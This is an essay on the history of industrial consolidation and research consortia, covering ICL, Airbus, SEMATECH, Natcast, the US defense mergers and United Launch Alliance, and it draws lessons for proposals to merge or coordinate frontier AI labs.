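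The first 2900 machines appeared in October 1974, six years after the merger. They could emulate the older computers, but customers had to convert their programs to get the full benefit. The merger was meant to strengthen ICL against IBM, but choosing a single product line gave customers an opportunity to leave, because those who had to convert anyway could just as easily consider IBM.

The 2900 was still a good computer, and it became ICL's most successful line. The company got into serious trouble only around 1980, when a recession and a strong pound hurt its sales and IBM cut its prices. Margaret Thatcher's government disliked rescuing companies, but many of its departments depended on ICL machines. In March 1981 the government guaranteed £200 million of the company's bank loans and soon brought in new managers. They turned to Fujitsu for chips and cut the workforce, which fell from 33,000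 in 1980 to 20,000 in 1985.

Britain had merged its computer makers into ICL to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. STC, a British telephone-equipment company, bought ICL in 1984. Fujitsu bought 80 percent of ICL in 1990 for £743 million, which left Britain with a foreign supplier. The ICL name disappeared in 2002.

### Why did Airbus do better?

Seabright's *National and European Champions* describes how Airbus's success led to calls, especially in France, to apply its model to other industries. France's CII, Germany's Siemens and the Dutch company Philips had already tried this in computers. In 1973 they formed Unidata, which split the work on a range of computers among its members, much as Airbus did with aircraft. It collapsed in 1975 after the French government decided to merge CII with an American-controlled company. Unidata was too short-lived to prove much, but it suggests that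 the form of the partnership does not explain Airbus's success.

The speed at which products went out of date probably mattered more, because a government that can wait twenty years for a profit is much less useful when the product is outdated in five. Airbus could build the A300 for 36 years and still sells versions of an aircraft from the 1980s, so it had time to recover from a bad start. ICL spent six years on a new range of mainframes, and within a few years of the launch, smaller and cheaper computers were taking over some of the mainframes' work.

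Airbus also began with a new aircraft, so its members did not have to abandon a successful product or force customers to switch. ICL started with two sets of customers and had to disappoint at least one. Airbus ran into similar trouble with the A380, when its sites had to work with each other's designs. Merged AI labs would also have to reconcile separate code and methods.

Airbus could not survive on orders from Air France and Lufthansa, so it had to persuade foreign airlines like Eastern to buy its planes. Their orders were a test that Airbus's governments could not easily fake. ICL also exported, but its protected sales to the British government gave it less reason to notice when its computers were falling behind.

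The two mergers also had opposite effects on competition. No European maker alone had been selling enough airliners to threaten Boeing, but together they formed a company that could, which gave airlines around the world more choice. Airbus did this even though it absorbed possible rivals within Europe, and even though the British government refused in 1970 to fund a competing wide-body airliner from the British Aircraft Corporation.

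The merger that created ICL left British customers with one fewer domestic supplier and did not give IBM a much stronger competitor. It also ended English Electric's attempt to build computers that followed IBM's design. That strategy was risky, and RCA, the American company that had supplied the design for English Electric's System 4, left the computer business in 1971. But Fujitsu later did very well with IBM-compatible mainframes, an option ICL had given up. An independent English Electric might have failed too, but a British company would still have been trying to build IBM-compatible computers.

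Supporters of a multinational AI project sometimes cite Airbus. The comparison would suit a group of countries whose developers were too small to compete. But the frontier labs already compete with each other, so merging them would remove competitors, as the creation of ICL did.

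## SEMATECH: rivals share research and stay separate, 1987 to 1996

American chipmakers in the 1980s faced a foreign threat much like the one that had led Britain to create ICL, but they pooled only some of their research and remained separate companies. In 1985 Japan overtook the United States as the world's largest producer of semiconductors, or computer chips. Japanese firms were strongest in memory chips, which store data. Several companies can make memory chips to the same specification, so buyers choose mostly on price and reliability. The Pentagon worried that American weapons would depend on foreign chips, and in February 1987 one of its advisory boards published a report on the danger.

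In the 1970s, Japan's government sponsored the VLSI Project, in which rival firms worked together on making chips for large computers. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) reports that observers later credited the project, and similar work at the state telephone company, with helping Japanese firms catch up.

### Permission to cooperate

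American companies that tried the same thing risked antitrust lawsuits, in which a private party that proves illegal collusion can collect three times its losses. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the risk. Companies that registered a joint research venture owed only the actual losses if they lost in court, and courts had to weigh the venture's benefits against any harm to competition. The act did not legalize collusion, and it did not cover joint production until 1993. Companies had registered more than 575 consortia by the end of 1995.

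The old law may not have been much of an obstacle. *Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation* (Webre 1990), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, cites surveys in which companies announced nearly one joint production venture a week without the act's protection. Webre thought an adversarial business culture was a likelier reason for American firms' reluctance to cooperate. The 2026 dispute over an antitrust exemption for AI labs again raised the question of whether competitors need legal protection to work together.

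Fourteen companies, including IBM, Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments and AT&T, formed SEMATECH (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology) in 1987 and 1988. Together, the fourteen had about 80 percent of American chipmaking capacity. The budget was roughly $200 million a year. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, matched the total up to $100 million.

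SEMATECH could not sell chips, and its members could do whatever research they liked on their own. More than half of its 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, were on loan from member companies for six to thirty months, and they took what they learned back to those companies. Congress limited the Pentagon's power to change the research program, so the companies were in charge. Only American-owned firms could join. SEMATECH turned away the American arm of a Japanese chipmaker in 1988, though accounts differ on whether it was Hitachi or NEC.

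### What the members would not share

A chip factory builds circuits on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, in more than a hundred steps. Small adjustments at each step affect the yield, the percentage of chips that work. Two companies with the same machines can therefore have very different costs, and each company's recipe is among its most valuable secrets.

SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget internally, mainly on a factory in Austin where members would work together to develop and demonstrate advanced production methods. In its second year it began moving toward helping the companies that supplied chipmaking equipment. Ham and colleagues say it did so mainly because members did not want to share production methods that were critical to competing with each other.

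GAO, the agency that audits federal programs for Congress, gives a different reason in *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). The report describes a 1989 internal study that found members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. At that rate, many of the suppliers might not have survived. The two explanations are compatible, since helping the suppliers was urgent and members could do it together without revealing their recipes. Webre points out that this work affected competition among the suppliers but not among most of the members paying for it.

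SEMATECH's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, roughly half its budget. By 1992 it was using only about 60 percent of its factory's capacity and had stopped working on testing and packaging finished chips.

The new program produced less dramatic but useful results. SEMATECH developed common methods for testing equipment, so a supplier did not have to prove the same machine differently to each customer. It also worked on common software standards for factories. Members agreed to tell their main suppliers more about their plans and how machines performed in use, and 23 of the 26 suppliers that GAO interviewed said relations had improved. When engineers from rival firms compared notes, they often found they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with the same problems.

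The suppliers also feared that information about their machines would leak to competitors through SEMATECH's Austin facility, so the consortium moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' own sites and generally let them keep the intellectual property. A consortium of AI labs would probably have the same difficulty with algorithmic secrets, and might find it easier to cooperate on testing or on protecting data centers.

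Members also wanted an advantage in return for their money. At first, a supplier that improved a machine with SEMATECH's help could sell it only to members for a year. But Japan bought 42 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 1991, and a supplier shut out of that market would struggle to survive. That year SEMATECH replaced the one-year restriction with a right for members to order and receive new machines first. From then on, SEMATECH was also improving machines that Japanese chipmakers could buy, although it was supposed to help American chipmakers beat them.

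### A good machine that nobody bought

The most expensive failure was GCA, a Massachusetts company that made wafer steppers, the machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon. GCA built the first one in the 1970s and dominated the market until 1985, when its machines kept breaking down and stopping customers' production lines. Nikon and Canon of Japan offered good alternatives, and GCA's revenue fell by half in a year.

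GCA received an estimated $60 million to $80 million from SEMATECH over five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Computer Chip Venture Faces Setback*. With that support, GCA developed a new stepper that many people in the industry considered better than anything from Nikon or Canon. In January 1993, SEMATECH used it to make advanced chips entirely on American equipment. But GCA had sold only a handful of steppers in several years. Plant managers remembered the breakdowns of 1985, and chipmakers did not want to depend on a supplier that might close. Their reluctance to buy made closure more likely. GCA's parent company put it up for sale and shut it down later in 1993.

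SEMATECH's members had helped pay for GCA's recovery, but they had no obligation to buy its machines. William Spencer, SEMATECH's chief executive, said the consortium was concerned with technology and had never promised suppliers commercial success. That was a reasonable position for a research body, but it did little for the Pentagon, which wanted a dependable American source. The Dutch company ASML later bought SVG Lithography, the remaining American maker of these machines, and now makes all of the world's most advanced ones.

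A sole buyer like NASA could have kept GCA in business by ordering its machines. But the buyer might also have had to keep ordering them if they fell behind again, as NASA kept buying the Space Launch System.

### Companies that left or stayed out

Members could leave after giving two years' notice. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had stopped developing ways to make better chips and was instead giving money to equipment companies. Leaving did not ruin Micron, a memory maker that was still the world's fifteenth-largest chipmaker in 1995.

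Smaller firms objected to the membership dues. A company with $20 million in sales would have paid the $1 million minimum, or 5 percent of its revenue, while one with $5 billion would have paid the $15 million maximum, or 0.3 percent. Small companies also found it hard to spare their best engineers for a year or more in Austin. GAO interviewed executives from ten firms outside the consortium, and most gave their firm's size and the dues as the main reason for not joining. Their companies generally got little from SEMATECH's research, although half the executives thought it was helping the industry as a whole at least moderately.

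These complaints conflict. Lower dues or free access to results would have helped small firms but given large ones less reason to pay. A merger avoids the problem because one owner gets all the results, but a dissatisfied division of a merged company cannot leave the way Micron left SEMATECH.

### Did members spend less on research?

The best-known study is by Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*. It uses the accounts of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, including six SEMATECH members. Larger members such as IBM are missing because chips were not their main business. For each company and year, the study estimates:

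research ÷ sales = *a* × membership + *b* × (last year's research ÷ sales) + effects for company, year and age

Membership is 1 in years when the company belonged to SEMATECH and 0 otherwise, so *a* measures how membership changed research spending. The company effects account for lasting differences between firms, and the year effects account for booms and slumps that affected all firms.

Most of the estimates implied that SEMATECH lowered its members' research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales, compared with what they would otherwise have spent. Irwin and Klenow took 1.4 percent as typical, applied it to the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, and concluded that the reduction was about $300 million a year. Members' average research spending rose after 1987, from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales, but other firms' spending rose much faster, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent.

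A cut like this can be good or bad for the public. Suppose fourteen companies each plan to spend $1 million testing the same new machine. If SEMATECH tests it once and shares the results, the companies learn just as much and save $13 million between them. But if the government pays half the cost of a $1 million project that a company would have done anyway, taxpayers replace $500,000 of private research spending and nobody learns anything extra. The company's accounts would show a fall in research spending in both cases.

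The government contributed about $100 million a year, so if each government dollar replaced a private one, that would explain only about a third of the estimated $300 million cut. If the estimate is right, less duplication probably explains much of the rest. However, GAO found that some members with government contracts were charging part of their SEMATECH dues back to the government, which made the public share somewhat more than half.

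Irwin and Klenow favored the duplication explanation and concluded that it weakened the case for a subsidy. If sharing research saves companies money, they have every reason to do it without one. A subsidy makes more sense when it gets companies to do research that mostly benefits others, but if SEMATECH's subsidy had done that, members' spending should have gone up.

In *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), Flamm and Wang disputed both the reasoning and the numbers. They argued that sharing can increase research, because later projects that were too expensive before may become worth doing once companies split the cost of basic groundwork. They had some of the original data but could not reproduce many of the results. One estimate, published as a cut of 1.04 percentage points, came out at 0.01. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making or designing chips. When Flamm and Wang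 added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, the results still suggested that members had cut research somewhat, but the margins of error were very large.

Neither study can show whether the research members dropped was duplication. Two companies working on the same problem may try different methods. The Manhattan Project needed several methods of separating uranium because nobody knew which would work.

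*Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (Link, Teece and Finan, 1996) tried to measure the benefits directly by asking members what a sample of completed projects had been worth to them, then calculated a rate of return. Members had not consistently tracked these benefits, so some of the figures were guesses. Where a company declined to guess, the study counted the benefit as zero, which probably made the total too low. It did not try to estimate the return to the public. Intel reportedly believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and efficiency, in return for paying about $17 million a year. A dissertation by John Horrigan found that SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the share prices of members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, but had little effect on those of specialist chipmakers such as Intel.

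The official audits are better evidence of how SEMATECH was managed than of what it achieved, because they cannot show what the industry would have done without it. GAO's *Assessment of the Financial Audit for SEMATECH's Activities in 1991* (1992) found no reason to doubt the outside accountants' opinion of the books, and those clean accounts show that SEMATECH spent the money properly. The Pentagon also agreed to pay its share in monthly rather than quarterly advances.

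### Did SEMATECH revive the American industry?

SEMATECH originally aimed for American chipmakers to match Japan by the end of 1991 and lead the world by mid-1993. American firms recovered the lead. Spencer estimates in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *193-nanometer lithography next challenge for Sematech* that the United States had 43 percent of the world market and Japan had 37 percent, and he says SEMATECH had achieved its purpose.

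The timing makes it hard to credit SEMATECH with most of the industry's recovery. Profits began to rise in 1988, when SEMATECH was just starting work and had not yet turned to equipment suppliers. Better equipment takes years to develop, install and adjust. In July 1992, more than four years after the recovery began, GAO found SEMATECH on schedule to show by the end of that year that it could make state-of-the-art chips using only American equipment. Japanese factories still had better yields.

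Irwin and Klenow list three other causes that may explain most of the recovery. The dollar had fallen sharply since 1985, which made American chips cheaper abroad. Japan had promised in a 1986 trade agreement to stop selling chips below cost and to buy more foreign ones. Demand was also shifting from memory chips, where Japan led, to microprocessors, which run a computer's programs. Intel led in microprocessors and by 1995 was the largest chipmaker in the world.

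South Korean competition also helps explain why Japan's share fell, because it took sales from Japanese memory makers, but it does not explain why the American share rose. Samsung, which specialized in memory, ranked fifth in the world by 1995. The trade agreement probably also helped Korean companies expand by keeping Japanese memory prices up.

SEMATECH could still have made a smaller contribution alongside these changes. Better-tested equipment would have helped American factories whatever they made, and executives at member firms told GAO that the consortium had led them to buy more of it from American suppliers. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that SEMATECH helped some suppliers and made its members' factories somewhat more efficient during a recovery that had other, larger causes.

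### Giving up the subsidy

Congress had expected to fund SEMATECH for five years, ending in 1992. That year DARPA proposed replacing its grant with competitive awards for particular projects, but three congressional committees recommended another $100 million. GAO pointed out that nobody had set criteria for ending the funding. SEMATECH officials suggested continuing it until one of the largest members decided to leave. Congress renewed the funding in 1993.

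In mid-1994 SEMATECH announced that it would stop relying on the grant, and federal funding ended in fiscal 1996 by mutual agreement. SEMATECH may have given up less than it seemed to, since Irwin and Klenow cite reports of an unwritten understanding from 1987 that the money would stop after ten years if the consortium succeeded. Still, subsidized programs seldom give up public funding on schedule. Airbus, for example, was still drawing public loans more than fifty years after its founding.

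The financing made leaving easier because members had paid half the cost from the beginning and could judge whether the work was worth the money. After the subsidy ended, members paid about $150 million a year, more than their earlier share of roughly $100 million, although the total budget was smaller. Flamm and Wang regard this as the only certain evidence that most members found SEMATECH valuable. It does not prove that taxpayers got good value, since companies willing to pay the full cost in 1997 might have paid more of it in 1988.

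SEMATECH also gave up its nationality rule. Moving the industry to larger wafers, 300 millimeters across, would cost suppliers so much, more than $10 billion, that no one company and perhaps no one country could lead the move. In late 1995 SEMATECH set up a subsidiary to work on it, with thirteen members including Samsung, Taiwan's TSMC and the Dutch company Philips. Ham and colleagues report that the members paid all the subsidiary's costs. By 1999 the whole consortium had become International SEMATECH.

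### Natcast

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $11 billion for chip research and required a National Semiconductor Technology Center run as a partnership between government and industry. The Commerce Department chose a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run the center and awarded it $7.4 billion in agreements signed between November 2023 and January 2025.

Natcast signed up 200 companies and universities as members and planned three research facilities. It made its largest award, $825 million, for a site in New York where members could work with the most advanced kind of lithography, the field in which GCA had failed.

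In August 2025, under a new administration, Commerce canceled the award after consulting the Justice Department and concluding that Natcast's creation violated federal law. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Natcast CEO Letter* (2025) also objected that the award provided virtually all of Natcast's funding, through advance payments that the department had little discretion to withhold. Daniel Goetzel, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, says Natcast got two weeks' notice. It laid off its staff and closed in September, before its research facilities were running, so we can't judge from its record whether the research would have been any good.

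Companies provided half of SEMATECH's budget, so they could have kept a smaller program going if the Pentagon had withdrawn in 1990. Natcast planned to charge membership fees, but it had no comparable source of money when the federal funding stopped.

GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) estimates that the change led to the loss of at least two years of planning and $64.1 million in closing costs. In April 2026 Commerce published a charter under which it would run the center itself. A month later it had not discussed the center with the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which the law requires it to involve. Meanwhile, it had begun awarding the research money to individual companies in return for shares, including $150 million to xLight for a new lithography light source. In August 2026 GAO found Commerce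 still had no detailed plan for the center, and the department agreed to write one.

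## The US defense mergers, 1993 to 2026

The Pentagon had helped pay for SEMATECH because it feared losing American suppliers of a vital component, but within a few years it was encouraging its own suppliers to merge. Defense spending had peaked in the mid-1980s and fell 17 percent under President George H. W. Bush, and President Clinton's first budget cut it by almost 8 percent more after inflation, according to *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins 2025). Factories built for the Cold War stood partly empty, and contractors included the cost of the empty space in what they charged the Pentagon.

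### The dinner and the deals

In 1993 Les Aspin, the defense secretary, invited the heads of 20 to 25 contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. Afterward his deputy, William Perry, showed them a chart of how many companies the Pentagon could afford to keep in each of 16 categories of equipment. Norman Augustine, who ran the contractor Martin Marietta, says in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) that the chart showed three companies in three of the categories, two in six and one in seven. Perry left the companies to work out who would merge with whom. The dinner became known as the "last supper" after Augustine called it that to a reporter the next day.

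That July the Pentagon also announced it would help pay for mergers. A merged company could charge the cost of closing plants, moving equipment and laying off workers to some of its existing contracts, but only if a Pentagon official expected the merger to save the government money overall or preserve a critical capability. Brookings' *Merger Mania*, a hostile account, reports that John Deutch, the Pentagon's head of purchasing, made the decision after the chief executives of Martin Marietta, Lockheed, Loral and Hughes pressed Perry for it. Critics called the policy "payoffs for layoffs". In 1994 Congress required a senior official to certify the expected savings using audited cost data. For later mergers it generally required savings of at least twice the cost.

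Northrop bought Grumman in May 1994, after Martin Marietta had dropped out of the bidding. According to Lockheed Martin's *A Merger of Equals*, Daniel Tellep, the head of Lockheed, called Augustine the evening Martin Marietta gave up on Grumman and proposed combining their two companies. Lockheed Martin began trading in March 1995. In 1997 Boeing absorbed McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon took over the defense businesses of Hughes and Texas Instruments.

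Lockheed Martin then tried to buy Northrop Grumman. The combined company would have made military aircraft as well as radars and electronic equipment that rival aircraft makers needed. The Justice Department sued to stop the deal in March 1998, this time with the Pentagon's support, and the companies abandoned it in July.

Mullins argues that the industry would have consolidated without the dinner. Donald Yockey, then in charge of Pentagon purchasing, had already told executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable, and Martin Marietta agreed to buy General Electric's aerospace business that November. Mullins also cites research by Nayantara Hensel, who found that defense mergers tracked mergers in the wider economy more closely than they tracked Pentagon spending.

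Pentagon support may have had less effect on whether companies wanted to merge than on whether regulators let them. When antitrust officials made the General Electric purchase difficult, Augustine told Perry that if he wanted the industry to consolidate, he should get his colleagues in government to cooperate. Antitrust officials were then much more accommodating until 1997.

### What the supplier counts leave out

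The most quoted figures come from the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). It reports that the number of aerospace and defense prime contractors fell from 51 to 5 after the start of the 1990s, and gives these counts of American suppliers by type of weapon:

| Weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
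| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the decline from 51 prime contractors to 5 had happened by 1998. The size of the decline depends on which companies count as prime contractors. *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake* (Clark 2022) starts from 15 major ones rather than 51. Some of the businesses that disappeared from the list were divisions of companies like General Electric, which sold them and carried on with other work. The five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract money rose less than the fall from 51 to 5 suggests, from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000.

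The table's rows also have problems. Acquisition Talk's *What's missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* points out that the word "expendable" excludes SpaceX, whose rockets are reusable. The table therefore omits the most important new competitor. The launch row also counts Boeing and Lockheed Martin as two suppliers, although they had combined their launch businesses in 2006. The satellite row includes Hughes, which had sold its satellite factory to Boeing in 2000.

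Concentration in defense may also be less unusual than the counts suggest. *Effective Competition and Market Concentration in the Defense Industrial Base* (Hyatt, 2023) compared two decades of Pentagon contracts with those of all other federal agencies and found tentative evidence that people overstate the problem of concentration in defense. This is only mildly reassuring, because a shortage of bidders matters more for missiles than for ordinary goods such as office furniture.

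Mergers can't explain most of the decline in the wider supplier base. The number of companies that contract directly with the Pentagon, most of them far smaller than Lockheed Martin, fell by 19,292 between fiscal 2015 and 2022. There were far too few mergers to account for that drop. A lack of money wasn't the reason either, because the Pentagon's contract spending grew by 2.7 percent a year after inflation over the same period. Supplier numbers had also fallen sharply before the big mergers. Mullins cites a 1989 study in which the number of companies supplying goods in key defense sectors fell by about two-thirds between 1982 and 1987, to 38,007. This happened during a military buildup, while foreign competition was driving many small manufacturers out of business. The big mergers may still have made life harder for subcontractors by leaving them fewer large customers, but nobody has shown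 that this caused many of them to leave.

### Promised savings and audited ones

By 1998 the Pentagon had approved payments for seven mergers and acquisitions, which it expected to save a net $3.3 billion between 1993 and 2000. It estimated that they had already saved $2.1 billion, according to GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring Costs Paid, Savings Realized, and Means to Ensure Benefits* (1998), but it had calculated that figure mostly with the same methods it used for the forecast. GAO's auditors examined ten of the contractors' business units and confirmed that selected changes had cut operating costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, but they did not confirm the $2.1 billion.

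The merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta accounted for about 70 percent of the expected savings, and some of those savings were doubtful. Lockheed Martin credited the merger with removing 1,153 support jobs from its missile and space business in 1995, but Lockheed had already planned, before the merger, to cut 849 jobs there. GAO calculated that this may have overstated the savings by $170 million. Another $489 million was supposed to come from better business practices, some of which the company admitted it could have adopted without merging.

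GAO also could not tell how much of the savings the Pentagon received through lower prices. The Navy bought 25 pieces of test equipment for $1,270,524 each before Martin Marietta acquired General Electric's aerospace business, and 25 more for $1,246,230 each afterward. The price fell about 2 percent, but workers also get faster with practice, and nobody could separate that effect from the effect of the merger.

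The timing of contracts helped the companies keep some of the savings. On average, they took 21 months after announcing a merger to include the savings in the rates they used to price new work. Before then, the Pentagon signed or modified more than 600 fixed-price contracts with them, worth about $3.9 billion. Officials rarely added a clause letting them reopen the price later, though one such clause took $1.8 million off a $48.5 million howitzer contract. GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998) reports that the companies also eliminated about 18,000 jobs.

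### How the mergers changed contracts

The best evidence on what happened next comes from *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020). The paper uses the Pentagon's records of unclassified contracts worth at least $25,000 from 1985 to 2001. According to NBER's *DoD Contractor Mergers Upped Use of No-Bid, Cost-Plus Deals* (2018), these records cover more than $3.5 trillion in spending and contain 4.3 million entries, one for each time an office signed or changed a contract. Each entry gives the supplier, product, number of bids and type of contract. The paper sorts the entries into 97 markets, such as guided missiles, ships and medical services.

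Simply comparing concentrated markets with competitive ones would be misleading. A company that invents a much better missile may win most of the market and also receive contracts without having to compete for them, even if no one has merged. Carril and Duggan therefore needed to isolate the changes in concentration that came from mergers. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, which squares each company's market share and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 1, and ten equal companies score 0.1. If companies with shares *a* and *b* merge and nothing else changes, the index rises by:

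(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

A merger therefore changes a market very little unless both companies were already selling in it. Before Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged, Martin Marietta had 20.7 percent of the category called weapons and Lockheed had 0.02 percent, so the formula predicts almost no change. In guided missiles, Lockheed had 21.6 percent and Martin Marietta had 4.9 percent, so the formula predicts a rise of about 0.02. The following year, the index rose by 0.006 in weapons and about 0.04 in guided missiles.

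Carril and Duggan added up these predicted changes for the four largest mergers: Northrop with Grumman, Lockheed with Martin Marietta, Boeing with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon with Hughes and Texas Instruments. They used only the part of each market's concentration that the predictions could explain to estimate *β* in:

outcome = market effect + year effect + *β* × HHI

The market and year effects work like the company and year effects in Irwin and Klenow's SEMATECH study.

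Suppose two companies that each hold 10 percent of a market merge, which raises the concentration index by 0.02. The estimates imply that the share of money the Pentagon awards without competition, or after only one bid, would rise by about 7 percentage points from an average of 42 percent. The share going to cost-plus contracts would rise by about 5 points from an average of 15 percent.

Carril and Duggan used the blocked merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to check whether companies were merging in markets where competition was already fading. If so, competition should also have fallen in the markets this deal would have affected, but it didn't. Carril and Duggan also ran the analysis on many randomly generated mergers. About 4 percent of these produced a statistically stronger result for competition than the real mergers did, and about 8 percent did so for contract type, so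 the evidence for the shift to cost-plus contracts is somewhat weaker.

### Why didn't costs rise?

Carril and Duggan looked in three ways for the higher costs that less competition and more cost-plus contracts would normally bring, and found no significant increase. Spending in the markets that the mergers had concentrated fell relative to other markets, but the records do not include quantities, so the Pentagon may just have bought less. Officials also changed and terminated contracts less often in those markets. Carril and Duggan take this as a sign of lower costs after signing, but a buyer with no alternative supplier may also be slower to cancel.

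The third test used 194 major weapons programs and compared those run by merging contractors with the rest. After a merger, a program's total cost was 1 to 2 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from a decrease of about 10 percent to an increase of slightly more than 10 percent, so a huge increase is unlikely, but the test could easily have missed one of 5 or 10 percent.

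Carril and Duggan think the most likely explanation is that the Pentagon was the main buyer, and often the only one. Lockheed Martin got about 70 percent of its revenue from the US government, so if it overcharged on one contract, it risked losing the next. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it directly. The mergers may also have cut companies' costs enough to offset higher profit margins. Contractors may have kept prices steady but delivered less, for example by cutting back on field tests. And if the mergers let the whole industry charge more, the programs used for comparison would have become more expensive too. Carril and Duggan acknowledge these possibilities, and that larger contractors may have gained more influence over the officials who bought from them. Even if the Pentagon's buying power did keep prices down, a merged AI project might not have one dominant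 customer.

Using a different measure, Hunter, Sanders and Huitink (2018) found in *Evaluating Consolidation and the Threat of Monopolies Within Industrial Sectors* that contracts in more concentrated sectors exceeded their cost ceilings more often, though officials terminated fewer of them. This correlation is weaker evidence than Carril and Duggan's comparison of markets, but it fits the idea that a buyer with few alternatives tolerates worse performance from its suppliers.

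### Patents and open competitions

The evidence about innovation is less direct. One measure is how often later inventors cite a company's patents. Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong found that citations to the large defense contractors' patents had fallen behind citations to other patents. LSE's *Bottom-up reforms to open up defense research contracting leads to greater innovation* (2021) reports that senior defense officials blame both consolidation and the Pentagon's failure to work with software start-ups. The patent figures cannot separate these causes. Commercial computing was advancing so fast that defense patents might have lost ground without any mergers. The figures also omit the contractors' most secret work, on which they do not publish patents.

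The same four economists found a cleaner test in the Air Force's research grants for small companies. In a conventional competition, the Air Force describes the technology it wants and companies apply to develop it. In 2018 it also began holding open competitions, in which companies suggest their own ideas. In *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje et al., 2025), the economists compared companies that narrowly won an award with those that narrowly lost in the same competition. The judges had rated these companies about equally, so later differences between them probably came from the award.

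Winning an open competition led to more commercial innovation and made the military more likely to adopt the company's technology. Winning a conventional competition had no positive effect on new technology, but it made the company more likely to win more grants from the same program. Open competitions attracted different companies, including less established ones, but Howell and colleagues found that this did not explain the whole difference in results.

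The study covers only small grants, so it doesn't show how the mergers affected the design of fighters or submarines. But it suggests that a buyer loses something when it decides in advance what it wants, however many suppliers it has. The leaders of the Manhattan Project nearly missed thermal diffusion for this reason, and NASA nearly missed lunar-orbit rendezvous.

### Stolen designs and missing suppliers

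Mergers left fewer prime contractors to protect from spies, but they did not protect the designs those companies shared with thousands of subcontractors. In 2016 a hacker broke into an Australian engineering firm with about 50 employees and took about 30 gigabytes of data, including material on the F-35 fighter. The F-35 is made by Lockheed Martin, which was formed by the merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta. One person ran the engineering firm's computers, and some of its systems still used default passwords. The stolen files were commercially sensitive but not classified.

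Mergers can also make supply fragile, as the market for large rocket motors shows. Two American companies made these motors when Northrop Grumman bought one of them, Orbital ATK, in 2018. Regulators allowed the purchase on the condition that Northrop supply its rivals on fair terms. Northrop and Boeing were then competing to build the Air Force's next land-based nuclear missile, and Boeing's design used Orbital ATK motors. Boeing withdrew in 2019, and Clark reports that one reason given was its dependence on a supplier its rival now owned. Northrop won the contract in 2020 as the only bidder.

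Clark wrote in 2022 that having a single bidder had probably saved at least a year of development, and that it was not yet clear whether the price would rise. By July 2024 the Pentagon's estimate for the whole program was $141 billion, 81 percent above its 2020 estimate. Most of the increase came from silos and command systems rather than the missile, so the merger can't be blamed for all of it. But the Air Force had no second company to turn to when it learned of the increase. Regulators took a harder line in 2022, when they sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying the other large motor maker, Aerojet Rocketdyne, and Lockheed dropped the deal.

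Mergers were only one cause of the shortages that appeared when the United States began sending large quantities of weapons to Ukraine. After the Cold War, the government cut its own ammunition plants from 28 to 13 between 1990 and 2001, and contractors' plants fell from 163 to 69. Mullins argues that the Pentagon lost its ability to expand production because it kept choosing the cheapest option and did not pay anyone to maintain spare capacity. More competitors alone would not have solved this, since a company that has to offer the lowest price has little reason to keep an idle production line.

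### United Launch Alliance

Military space launch went from two competitors to one and then back to two, which allows a rough comparison of the market with and without a monopoly. In the late 1990s the Air Force supported two new rockets, Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed Martin's Atlas V. It expected commercial satellite companies to buy many of the launches and share the fixed costs, but that market collapsed. In 2003 the Air Force took seven launches away from Boeing as punishment for obtaining thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's confidential documents during the original competition, and Lockheed Martin sued the company.

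In May 2005 the two companies proposed to combine their launch businesses and drop the lawsuit. They promised to save the government $100 million to $150 million a year. The Federal Trade Commission concluded that the deal would harm competition. It still let the merger proceed in October 2006, because the Pentagon wanted to be sure of keeping both rockets so that one could fly if the other was grounded. The merged business, United Launch Alliance (ULA), started work that December.

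ULA was reliable but expensive. By 2015 it had completed 100 launches without losing a satellite. The Air Force bought the rockets at fixed prices but paid for launch crews, pads and engineering through a separate cost-plus contract, which came to about $1 billion a year regardless of how many rockets ULA launched. In 2012 the Pentagon had to justify the program to Congress because the estimated cost per launch had risen more than 50% above the approved baseline.

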